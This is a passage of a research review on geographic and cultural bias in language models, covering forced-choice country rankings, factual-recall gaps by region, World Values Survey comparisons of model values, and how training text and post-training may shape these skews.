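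Saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training showed a similar sequence. In the earliest available copy of the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, familiarity was the best predictor of the answer in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar item is usually the wrong answer. The largest version later learned to compare countries by size, but the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never did.

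Chan and colleagues showed causation only in the small models, because they could not retrain OLMo 2 on different text. Even in the small models, evening out the mentions also changed the subject matter. For example, it could replace passages about American politics with ones about tropical fruit in Madagascar, so part of the effect may come from the change of subject.

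## What models say about places and the people who live there

Several audits test chatbots with questions such as whether the French or the Brazilians are smarter. Unlike the countries' sizes, the answer can't be looked up, so a chatbot that answers has to rely on associations it has learned.

### Twenty million forced choices

*The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), is the largest audit. Graham is the geographer who mapped Wikipedia's coverage. Between March and May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions. A typical one was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They wrote 311 such comparisons, on subjects including safety, bread, beauty and body odour, and applied them to countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. In a separate instruction, they told the model to reply with only a name, ending with "You have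 to pick one."

The researchers asked about every pair of countries twice, once in each order, because in early tests the model always chose the first country for some questions. With 197 countries and territories, each comparison took 197 × 196, or 38,612, questions. A country gains a point for each rival it beats in both orders and loses a point for each rival that beats it in both. If the two answers disagree, or the model refuses to choose, neither country's score changes. For example, if Kenya beats 90 countries, loses to 70 and ties with 36, its score is 90 − 70 = 20, on a scale from −196 to 196.

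| Question | Ranked high | Ranked low |
|---|---|---|
| Where are people smarter? | All high-income countries, plus others such as China and India | Most of Africa, with Chad last |
| Where are people more artsy? | France first, then much of Western Europe and the Americas | Much of Africa, the Arabian Peninsula and parts of Central Asia |
| Where is the bread better? | France first | Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula |
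| Where are the vibes better? | Costa Rica first | North Korea last |

Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries to rank above the middle on intelligence. Similarly, richer Brazilian states such as São Paulo and Minas Gerais scored high on the same question, while Amazonas and Maranhão, in the poorer north, scored much lower. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model tended to rate people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or wealthy residents. The pattern held when the researchers asked where people were uglier or smellier, so the model was not just naming the best-known neighbourhood every time.

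Rich countries did not win everything, however. Iran came first for poetry, and both Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music.

### Five proposed types of bias

Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings with five overlapping types of bias:

- Availability bias favours places with plenty of text that is easy to collect, especially in English. French bread is famous in food writing everywhere, while African breads such as kisra appear in little of it.
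- Pattern bias comes from what the text repeats, however much of it there is. If phrases like "smart Finns" are common online, the model will tend to pick Finland as smarter without consulting any evidence about education.
- Averaging bias reduces many different sources to one familiar impression. Iran's first place for poetry probably reflects the fame of medieval poets such as Rumi, with little input from modern Iranian writing.
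- Trope bias repeats stereotypes that are too mild for post-training to remove. The model ranked North Korea as the stingiest country, which probably reflects its bad press in general.
- Proxy bias replaces a vague quality with something countable. The United States and Israel ranked high for entrepreneurial spirit, perhaps because English-language media report their start-ups and venture capital so often. Street traders and other informal businesses in poorer countries leave few such figures.

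These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them by studying the maps. They did not count phrases in any training text, and they left statistical comparisons with other data for later papers. They also use a shortage of text to explain opposite results. They say it puts African countries near the bottom for bread but helps Iran come first for poetry because a few famous names dominate the little text there is. Unless they specify in advance when a shortage of text will raise a country's ranking and when it will lower it, almost any ranking would fit their theory.

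Researchers could test the theory by tracing an open model's rankings to its corpus. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's corpus, so this audit can't show whether a ranking came from Wikipedia, other web pages or post-training.

### An earlier test of likeability, looks and intelligence

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate 2,000 locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9, relative to all other inhabited places. They gave the models each location's coordinates, address and nearby places.

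The researchers first checked that such ratings can contain real information. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings for infant mortality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the true figures. They then asked the models to rate the average intelligence, attractiveness, likability, morality and work ethic of each place's residents. The models tended to give lower ratings to much of Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia, and higher ones to North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia.

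The first three columns of figures below show how closely the ratings followed infant survival, which the researchers used to represent living conditions. The study did not compare the ratings with income, although people often summarise the result as a bias towards high incomes.

| Model | Intelligence | Attractiveness | Likability | Average bias score, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
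| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

As a control, the researchers asked for ratings of things that hardly vary between places, such as residents' body temperature. The models' ratings of these showed little agreement, so the rating format alone does not explain why their ratings of intelligence agreed.

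A rank correlation shows whether ratings rise with living conditions, but not by how much. A model that rates every rich place 5.1 and every poor place 5.0 can have a high correlation. The bias score is therefore the correlation multiplied by the ratings' average distance from their mean and by the square of the share of questions the model answered. Gemini Pro had a bias score of 0.54 for intelligence and a correlation of 0.67, so its ratings were on average at least about 0.8 points (0.54 / 0.67) from their mean, a visible difference on a ten-point scale.

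GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.01 for intelligence. But when the researchers calculated its ratings from the probabilities behind its answers, their correlation with infant survival rose from 0.22 to 0.59. The researchers found that this method can reveal a consistent order even when ratings differ by only hundredths of a point. GPT-4 Turbo had thus learned the same association as the other models, but users would see hardly any of it in its answers.

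### Getting the facts wrong

Other audits use questions that have right answers. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. It measured error as the difference between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. If unemployment is 4% and a model gives 5%, the error is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2.

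The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income.

Some figures are easier to predict for rich countries. A model with no information about Denmark can still predict that everyone there has electricity. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was also large for carbon dioxide emissions and unemployment, which vary a good deal among rich countries.

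Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text matters, but they leave the cause open. The World Bank publishes these figures for nearly every country, and the models' training text probably included its data, since some models attributed made-up figures to the World Bank. Models may still fail to reproduce a number that is in the corpus if few other pages repeat it.

In the one test of live search, a Cohere model's average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231 when it could retrieve web pages, and the gap between income groups shrank from 0.15 to 0.02. This suggests that the original gap was largely due to the model failing to recall facts, a problem that a chatbot with search can partly avoid.

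Newer tests still find regional gaps. *ListQA* (2026) tests whether models can recall lists of facts from Wikipedia. Models of every family and size did worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on those about South America, North America and Europe, so the results don't simply follow wealth. But 78% of the questions concern North America, so the scores for other continents rest on far fewer questions.

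*TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions. Models recalled more about countries with higher GDP, higher human development and more years of schooling. Its events come from Wikipedia, so it omits regions where Wikipedia lists too few. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model tested checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

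How well models answer also depends on the kind of question. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, tested models on over 12,000 questions about local knowledge, drawn from census data, local news and social media. On the census questions, the models showed serious weaknesses in handling numbers. Part of the error in WorldBench may therefore come from asking for numbers, although this would not explain why the errors were larger for poor countries.

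### Missing facts, stereotypes and real differences

A model might give the wrong literacy rate for Chad, pick Norwegians as smarter than Chadians, and pick Norway as safer than Chad. The literacy rate is a factual error, which better coverage or live search could correct. The answer about intelligence is a trait judgement, probably based on a learned stereotype, and an accurate literacy rate would not remove it. The answer about safety is right, and a model that picked Chad half the time for the sake of balance would give travellers bad advice.

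The silicon gaze audit includes all these kinds of questions and scores them the same way. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* stresses that the patterns were consistent across highly subjective prompts and more objective ones. But on some of the objective questions, an accurate model would also put rich countries first. Brazil's murder rate is around twenty times Germany's, so a model choosing Germany as the safer country is not evidence of bias. Kerche and colleagues warn against treating their rankings as correct or incorrect.

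One way to separate bias from real differences is to compare a model's ranking of places with a real statistic and look only at the errors. Manvi and colleagues did this for several statistics and found that the models ranked population density too low in Africa and India, and infant mortality too low in South and Southeast Asia. The second error makes those places look better than they are, so the models' factual errors did not always disfavour poorer places.

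No statistic can settle which country has smarter people. A model may be treating the question as one about schooling or test scores, which do differ between countries. But years of schooling largely reflect what a country can afford to offer its children, not how clever they are. Likewise, lower average incomes do not justify models' tendency to make Arab characters poor in stories. An audit that allows only one-word answers can't show how a model interpreted "smarter", so it can't distinguish a crude stereotype from a misreading of the question.

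### What happens when a model may decline to choose

The strongest objection to the silicon gaze results is that the model could not answer "neither". Forced choice amplifies a slight preference, and at the temperature of 0.1 that Kerche and colleagues used, a 60% preference becomes 98%. A country barely ahead of every rival could therefore get nearly the maximum score. The answers also did not always fit a single ranking, because the model could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

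*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of a neutral option. Earlier researchers had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. The 2025 test used 11 of the same countries and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle option in every comparison. When the researchers removed that option, leaving four points, its answers ranked the countries.

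This could mean that the ranking is a product of the test, or that GPT-4o has learned associations that post-training normally keeps out of its answers. The probabilities behind GPT-4 Turbo's ratings support the second explanation, at least in that model. Whether a hidden association matters depends on how the model is used. Someone chatting about countries may never encounter it, but it could affect the result when a company has a model choose between two job applicants, because that is also a forced choice.

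Forcing a single answer also affects newer models. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested which country's rules and institutions seven models, including GPT-5.4, assume when answering questions. Asked in English with no added instruction, the American models assumed American rules in 29.2% of answers. The share rose to 69.6% when they had to give a single answer. Most of the lean towards American rules in the forced answers therefore didn't appear in ordinary ones, though 29.2% is still a lot for users outside the United States.

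Some audits count any choice between regions as bias. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 prompts, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK, usually with an instruction to answer in one word. GPT-3.5 chose a region in 95 cases, GPT-4o in 58 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25. The score doesn't depend on which region the model chose, so a model that picked India and the UK equally often would count as extremely biased. The results are better evidence of how readily models from 2024 made an unjustified choice than of favouritism towards the West.

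A model may also rank places when it has no basis for doing so. For *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, Kayser-Bril (2026) asked four open models for lists of European cities. If a model were judging intelligence, the cities high on its "most intelligent" list should be low on its "most stupid" list, but only Google's Gemma 3 showed any tendency towards this. Two others put Vienna or Stockholm near the top of almost every list. All four also ranked cities by a nonsense word, "applestogliggogistest". These models often seem to have been naming prominent cities, whatever the question. Audits of how models rank places should include reversed questions, as the silicon gaze study did for neighbourhoods, and meaningless ones.

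### Other languages and other questions

Kerche and colleagues asked their questions only in English, but the language of a question can make a large difference to which country's rules a model assumes. In tests that used both English and Chinese, American models given no added instruction assumed Chinese rules in 42.9% of answers to questions in Chinese, and American rules in 0.8%. When forced to give a single answer in English, Chinese models assumed American rules 81.1% of the time, more often than the American models did. The lean towards America therefore came largely from the language of the question rather than the developer's nationality.

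Judgements of countries may depend less on language. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar patterns in English, Russian and Chinese. Models associated Western industrialised countries with credibility and resilience in all three. The researchers take this as a sign that English text dominates what the models have learned. Some of the agreement could also come from the same facts about the countries appearing in all three languages.

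The models favoured Western countries on questions of credibility, but on breaches of international law they were harder on powerful, militarily active countries, whether Western or not. An audit of only one of these subjects would have missed this difference.

Models may show no rich-poor divide when answering open-ended requests. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, told models which country a user was in, then made requests unrelated to location, such as for a metaphor about time. When a short user profile named the country, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it unprompted in 16.0% of answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 17.2%. The rate had no significant link with a country's GDP per head. The study counted mentions but did not measure whether the models described poorer countries less favourably.

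### OpenAI's reply and what newer models refuse

Researchers found that ChatGPT ranked people in Mississippi as lazier than those in other states, and they think the model learned such stereotypes from text. OpenAI told Axios, for *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio*, that research using "forced-choice prompts and older models" does not reflect typical use or the behaviour of current models. It added that ChatGPT is designed to avoid endorsing stereotypes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI also said nobody intentionally programmed regional stereotypes into the chatbot, which is surely true but does not address the researchers' explanation.

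The complaint about forced choice is fair, but the pattern also appeared in one case without it. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT through its ordinary website for the best country in the world, it explained several ways to judge and gave examples for each. All the countries it named were rich, and most were Western.

The complaint about older models is also reasonable. The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because it cost a twentieth as much as the full GPT-4o, and the two gave different answers only 3% of the time in a test. But that test used only one question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. Both models can draw on laws and surveys to answer that, so they may agree less about where people are smarter. Neither result shows what OpenAI's later models would answer.

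About 16% of GPT-4o-mini's country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, most often on questions about stupidity, ugliness and laziness, and least often on questions about safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid judging societies. But their figure combines refusals with cases where the model changed its answer when the order of the countries changed. The model may have answered more consistently about safety because the evidence is clearer.

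The closest evidence on how often newer models refuse to answer concerns stereotypes about groups of people, not places. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity. Even for "Black person", it refused only 17.8% of prompts. It refused none of the equivalent prompts in Swahili, and Gemini refused none in either language. These refusals seem to depend on English wording, so a developer that tests only in English could overestimate how well its model avoids stereotypes in other languages.

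Good results on older tests also offer little reassurance. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten bias tests, mostly about gender, on ten leading models. Nearly every model scored close to zero on two well-known older tests, but other tests still found bias in the same models. Which models came out as most biased also varied from test to test. If the same is true of audits of places, OpenAI could improve its results on the silicon gaze questions without removing the associations behind them.

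## Surveys of model values and the doubts about them

Survey organisations have measured how many Indians and Americans think abortion is justifiable, whereas no reference data can show which country has the smartest people. Researchers put the same survey questions to a language model and compare its answers with each country's. The comparison shows which population the answers resemble, but not how the model will behave when someone asks it for advice.

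### The World Values Survey and its map

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, which researchers have conducted in more than 90 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten of its measures to two scores, which they used as the axes of a map of countries.

| Survival or self-expression | Traditional or secular-rational |
|---|---|
| Which national goals matter most, such as order or free speech | How important God is in your life |
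| How happy you are | Whether children should learn obedience and faith, or independence and determination |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | Whether abortion is justifiable |
| Whether you have signed or would sign a petition | How proud you are of your country |
| Whether most people can be trusted | Whether more respect for authority would be good |

On the first axis, people near the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those near the self-expression end care more about tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life. On the second axis, religion, obedience and national pride matter a great deal to people near the traditional end and much less to those near the secular-rational end. Western Europe and North America lean towards self-expression and secular-rational values, while India and many African countries lean towards survival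 and traditional ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) stresses that the map shows which countries are similar and does not rank them.

To place a country, researchers measure how far each of its average answers is from the overall average. Suppose the average rating for the importance of God is 7 out of 10 worldwide, with a standard deviation of 3. A country that averages 4 is then one standard deviation from the overall average on that question, towards the secular-rational end. The researchers then combine the scores on each axis, either weighting them equally or using factor analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights according to which answers tend to go together. They can do the same calculation with a model's answers.

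Some of the survey questions are poorly suited to a model. A chatbot has no life to rate as happy or unhappy, but one that learned to sound cheerful may answer that it is very happy and that most people can be trusted. Both answers shift its score towards self-expression values, whatever its training text contained about politics or religion.

### Three early studies

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models' responses to psychological measures with large cross-cultural datasets. The models' responses were unusual by human standards. On tests of thinking style, they most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance weakened with cultural distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70), with distance accounting for about half of the variation.

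*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared whole distributions of answers, because an average can hide disagreement within a country. It used questions from international opinion surveys and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers with the share of people in each country who chose them. A model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 70% would match a country where 70% of people chose that answer. The models' answers tended to resemble American opinion, and gaps between the models' answers and a country's survey results remained even when the prompt asked for that country's view.

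The best-known study to use the map is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024). They asked five OpenAI models the ten questions in English, using ten versions of an instruction to answer as an average human being, and placed the models on a map of 107 countries. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later models, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's for 71% to 81% of countries. Tao and colleagues attributed the lean to the training text but did not examine that text, and warned that the results might depend on the language and phrasing of the prompts.

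### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still lean towards self-expression. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *AI Worldviews* that The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models and most landed in the self-expression half of the map. The developer's country was a poor predictor of a model's position. A Google model and a Chinese one, Qwen 3.6 Flash, were close together at the far end of self-expression, while two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far apart.

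Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option, rather than to answer as a person would. The prompt described the population either as "a population of adults" or as people in one of 40 countries. The errors in the table are average distances on the map from the countries' latest survey results.

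| Model | Error, no country named | Error, country named | Excess self-expression, country named | Average lag behind latest survey (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 4.7 |

Countries are on average 0.40 from the centre of this map, so a model that always answered with the world average would have an error of 0.40. All four models did worse than that when the prompt named no country. Their answers about adults in general were therefore some way from the average of these countries, though the size of the error doesn't show in which direction. Naming the country cut the error by more than half. The models have evidently learned a lot about how values differ between countries, but a user who doesn't mention a country may not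 benefit from it.

The amount of training text does not explain which countries the models placed well. They were most accurate on Iran, with an average error of 0.09, and least accurate on Thailand, at 0.40. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were also among the five countries with the largest errors, even though Japanese has about eight times Persian's share of Common Crawl.

The last column of the table compares each model's picture of a country with several rounds of the survey. On average, the closest round was held four and a half to seven years before the latest one. Training text that accumulated over many years could produce this lag, but Daryani and colleagues did not test this. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference.

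### Does the questionnaire produce the Western lean?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the study by Tao and colleagues with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They used 30 versions of the instruction, ten each in a neutral, friendly and combative tone. Two models refused some questions and could not be placed on the map. In the neutral tone, the other ten all landed in the self-expression half, and their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues reported.

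However, the models' individual positions varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about three units apart. Four of the ten models were in the traditional half of the map, so the models agreed only on self-expression. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

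ratio = (variation when repeated + variation when reworded) ÷ variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 measurable cases (42%). The abortion question was the least reliable. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of the 29 other versions, though its answers typically differed by only about a point on a ten-point scale.

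This ratio is a good reason not to rank models by how Western they are, but it is weak evidence against a Western lean that they share. Suppose 12 models give homosexuality average ratings between 8 and 9, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between models, and each model's answers vary by 0.4. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or 1.3, which fails the test. Yet every model's average is far above that of a country that averages 3. To test whether the models resemble one country more than another, the denominator would have to be the variation between countries.

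Random variation also can't explain why the models all leaned the same way. If each of the ten models were equally likely to land in either half, the chance of all ten landing in the same half would be 1 in 512. The models are not fully independent, though, since three belong to the Qwen family and many probably learned from similar web pages. The choice of tone didn't create the lean either, since it appeared with neutral instructions, and the other two tones pushed the models further towards self-expression on average.

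Nguyen and Ahmad accept that the lean is consistent, but attribute it mainly to asking ten questions in English. They reason that if training text were responsible, models made for other cultures should move towards those cultures. All three Qwen models landed in the self-expression half of the map. AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, never answered the question about national pride, so it could not be placed on the map.

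AceGPT can't support much of this argument. A refusal doesn't show whether the model's answer would have been closer to Egypt's or Sweden's. The developers added the Arabic text to an existing model, so AceGPT doesn't show what happens when a model learns mainly from Arabic. Nguyen and Ahmad also questioned it only in English.

As an illustration, they filled in the missing answer with a neutral value, which put AceGPT at about 0.5 on the self-expression axis and 1.5 on the secular one, near East Asian and Eastern European countries and far from Arab ones. They take this as a sign that Arabic training did not bring the model closer to Arab values. But AceGPT scored lower on self-expression than any of the ten models they could place properly, so it was the furthest from the West on that axis. Its position is poor evidence for either side because it depends on an invented answer.

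The Qwen models are better evidence that a developer's country doesn't determine the result. They provide less evidence about the effect of training text, because Alibaba has not published their corpus and it may include a lot of English.

The questionnaire and the training text may both contribute to the lean in a model's answers, since a model asked a question in English draws most heavily on English text. If the lean disappeared when researchers asked in Arabic, the training text could still be the cause.

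### Wording, order and language

Small changes in wording can affect which questions look reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often refused the original question about how important God is. This rewording made the question the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, the ratio fell to 0.95. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, cites research in which rearranging the possible answers also changed how closely a model appeared to match a culture.

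Refusals cause a different problem, because they cluster on the questions that best separate countries. Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 versions. Training a model to avoid controversial opinions therefore makes it harder to place on the cultural map.

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models' answers were fairly consistent within one language but could differ between English and Chinese. They also found that Llama 2 models of different sizes differed more from one another than Llama 2 did from a rival model, Mixtral. A difference between a small Chinese model and a large American one may therefore be due to size rather than culture.

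Asking in the local language does not reliably solve the problem. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a test of seven models on 64 countries by other researchers, in which matching the language to the country brought the answers closer to local opinion. The improvement was modest compared with the advantage Western countries already had. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) likewise warns that a model skilled in a language may not reflect its speakers' values.

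### Models made for India

If training text shapes the values in a model's answers, models trained on text from elsewhere should give different answers. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Gemma. They asked each of the ten map questions 100 times.

None of the 12 models matched India on both axes. When the researchers asked in English without mentioning India, all six Indian models gave answers further from India's than the average American's are. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian brought the general models about 20% closer to India, but the Indian ones only 6%. Asking in Hindi brought the Indian models 18% closer, mainly because it moved them towards the United States.

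Agarwal and colleagues then used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans disagree. They measured how similar a model's distribution of answers was to each country's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated its lean:

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and US)

If a model's similarity is 0.42 to India and 0.53 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.50, its lean is (0.42 − 0.53) ÷ 0.50, or −0.22. This is 22% of the way from neutral to fully American. Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, leaned this far. Mistral 3.1, the French model Sarvam-M's developers started from, leaned less. No Indian model leaned significantly towards India when asked in English.

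One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of people called it somewhat or very good and 17% called it very bad. In the United States, 63% called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, which was closer to American than to Indian opinion but too one-sided to represent either well.

The researchers also tested how the models behave outside surveys. They had 115 Indians write short texts, some of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. These included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. One participant writing about India's Independence Day got a suggestion to celebrate with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions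 were still full of clichés such as "spices that tell a story". This is better evidence of a practical problem than a position on a map, because people may accept such suggestions without noticing the bias.

These results are weak evidence that training text has little effect on values, because at least four of the six developers started from an American or French model and trained it further on Indian languages. Their models therefore kept most of what they had learned from Western web pages. Much of the added text was also foreign in content. The developers of three of the models used software to translate English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages. Such text, for example a translated question about Thanksgiving, can teach a model good Hindi without teaching it anything about India.

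Krutrim-2 may be an exception, because Agarwal and colleagues think an Indian company trained it from scratch, but it still leaned towards the United States. Its corpus may also contain plenty of Western text. The study is therefore a good test of whether modest extra training gives a model Indian values, but not of what a mostly Indian corpus would do. The effects of extra training also vary with the model and the language, as *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (Masoud, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found with Arabic, Chinese and Japanese text.

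### GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*. They compared GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from Baidu, which also runs the encyclopedia Baidu Baike. Half of their 200 questions were about individualism (how far people put their own goals ahead of the group's), and the rest were about power distance (how far people accept that some have much more power than others).

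On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89. For power distance, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE Bot scored 0.76. In one question, a software engineer has to choose between a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to prioritize her own project, and ERNIE Bot advised her to help the team.

The differences are large, but the study was done too carelessly to rely on. The researchers asked each question only once, even though they used a setting that makes answers vary. They don't explain who or what turned the answers into scores, and they leave out the formula for their main measure of similarity to each country. Their description of the method gives ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as examples of Chinese models but doesn't specify which model they used. The paper also prints its main table of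 results twice.

*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS Nexus*, provides better support. It compared ChatGPT and ErnieBot and also found distinct cultural perspectives. But the comparison can't show whether training text caused the difference, because chatbots from different companies also differ in size, post-training and the laws their makers must obey.

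Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three smaller models, Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B, and found no advantage in predicting survey answers from a model's home country. They described 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, and asked each model to rate how important God would be to each kind of person, from 1 to 10. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the survey's latest round did not cover. The error is the average distance that a model's answers would have to move to match the real survey answers, divided by the maximum of nine points.

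None of the models did best on its own country or the substitute for it. Qwen did worst on China, with an error of 0.436, or almost four points. Over half of the Chinese respondents gave the lowest possible answer, while Qwen tended to answer 7 or 8.

This result comes from a single question, and Qwen was only about a third of the size of the other two models. The paper's figures for Gemma are also inconsistent. It describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everyone, including Chinese people, whose actual average answer was 2.8. That would make Gemma's error for China about (7 − 2.8) ÷ 9, or 0.47, but the paper reports 0.199. Qwen's poor result on China may be real, but it needs to be tested with more questions.

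### Does origin matter only when the text is cut off?

Shahid proposes that a model's origin matters only if its training text is largely cut off from Western sources, which could reconcile the Indian and Chinese results. On this account, ERNIE Bot reflects Chinese values because it was trained mainly on Chinese text, while the Indian models seem Western because they were trained on text from the Western web.

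Shahid compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi whose training text included Arabic, in 280 conversations about the Middle East. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers from 0 to 3 for habits such as treating the region's people as passive or Western ideas as universal. Falcon had the worse average, at 2.18 against 1.73 for GPT-4. Shahid acknowledges that the models also differ in size, so the gap may have nothing to do with Falcon's origin. No independent human scorers checked Claude's ratings.

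Even if the scores are accurate, they test only half of the proposal. Falcon was not cut off from Western text, so its result fits Shahid's explanation, but the same result would be expected if a model's origin never mattered. Testing the other half requires a model that was cut off from Western text. Shahid's only example is ERNIE Bot, and the evidence for it is the unreliable study by Fenech-Borg and colleagues. They say the Chinese model learned primarily from Chinese text, but don't say how much Western material it also learned from, directly or in translation.

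The explanation is plausible, because a small amount of local text is unlikely to outweigh a large Western corpus. But without a figure for how much of a model's text is Western, the explanation could fit almost any result. A researcher could attribute a Chinese model's Western answers to too much Western text in its corpus, or its Chinese answers to a corpus sufficiently cut off from Western text.

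Researchers could test the idea by training copies of one model on different shares of Western text, giving them all the same post-training, and surveying them in several languages. Companies such as Sarvam in India and Sakana in Japan are already building much larger national models. If they publish their corpora, researchers can at least check whether the models trained on the least Western text give the answers closest to local opinion.

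## Other causes of the same skews

Post-training, live search and a developer's written instructions can each skew a chatbot's answers too. So even if a model trained mostly on Indian text gave typically Indian answers, the text might not be the reason.

### Base models and their finished versions

The simplest way to look for an effect of post-training is to ask a model the same questions before and after it. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

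The similarity score is 1 when the model's answers match the group's exactly, and it falls as they get further apart on the answer scale. If everyone in a group chooses the first of four options and a model always chooses the second, the model is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The table compares an OpenAI base model with a later assistant.

| Group of Americans | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (assistant) | Difference |
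|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people with low incomes, and the assistant to liberals and people with high incomes. But the assistant matched every group, including liberals, less closely than the base model did. The assistant typically gave one option a probability above 99%, and hardly any group is that unanimous. Its answers were close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups. On religion, though, it was closest to conservatives.

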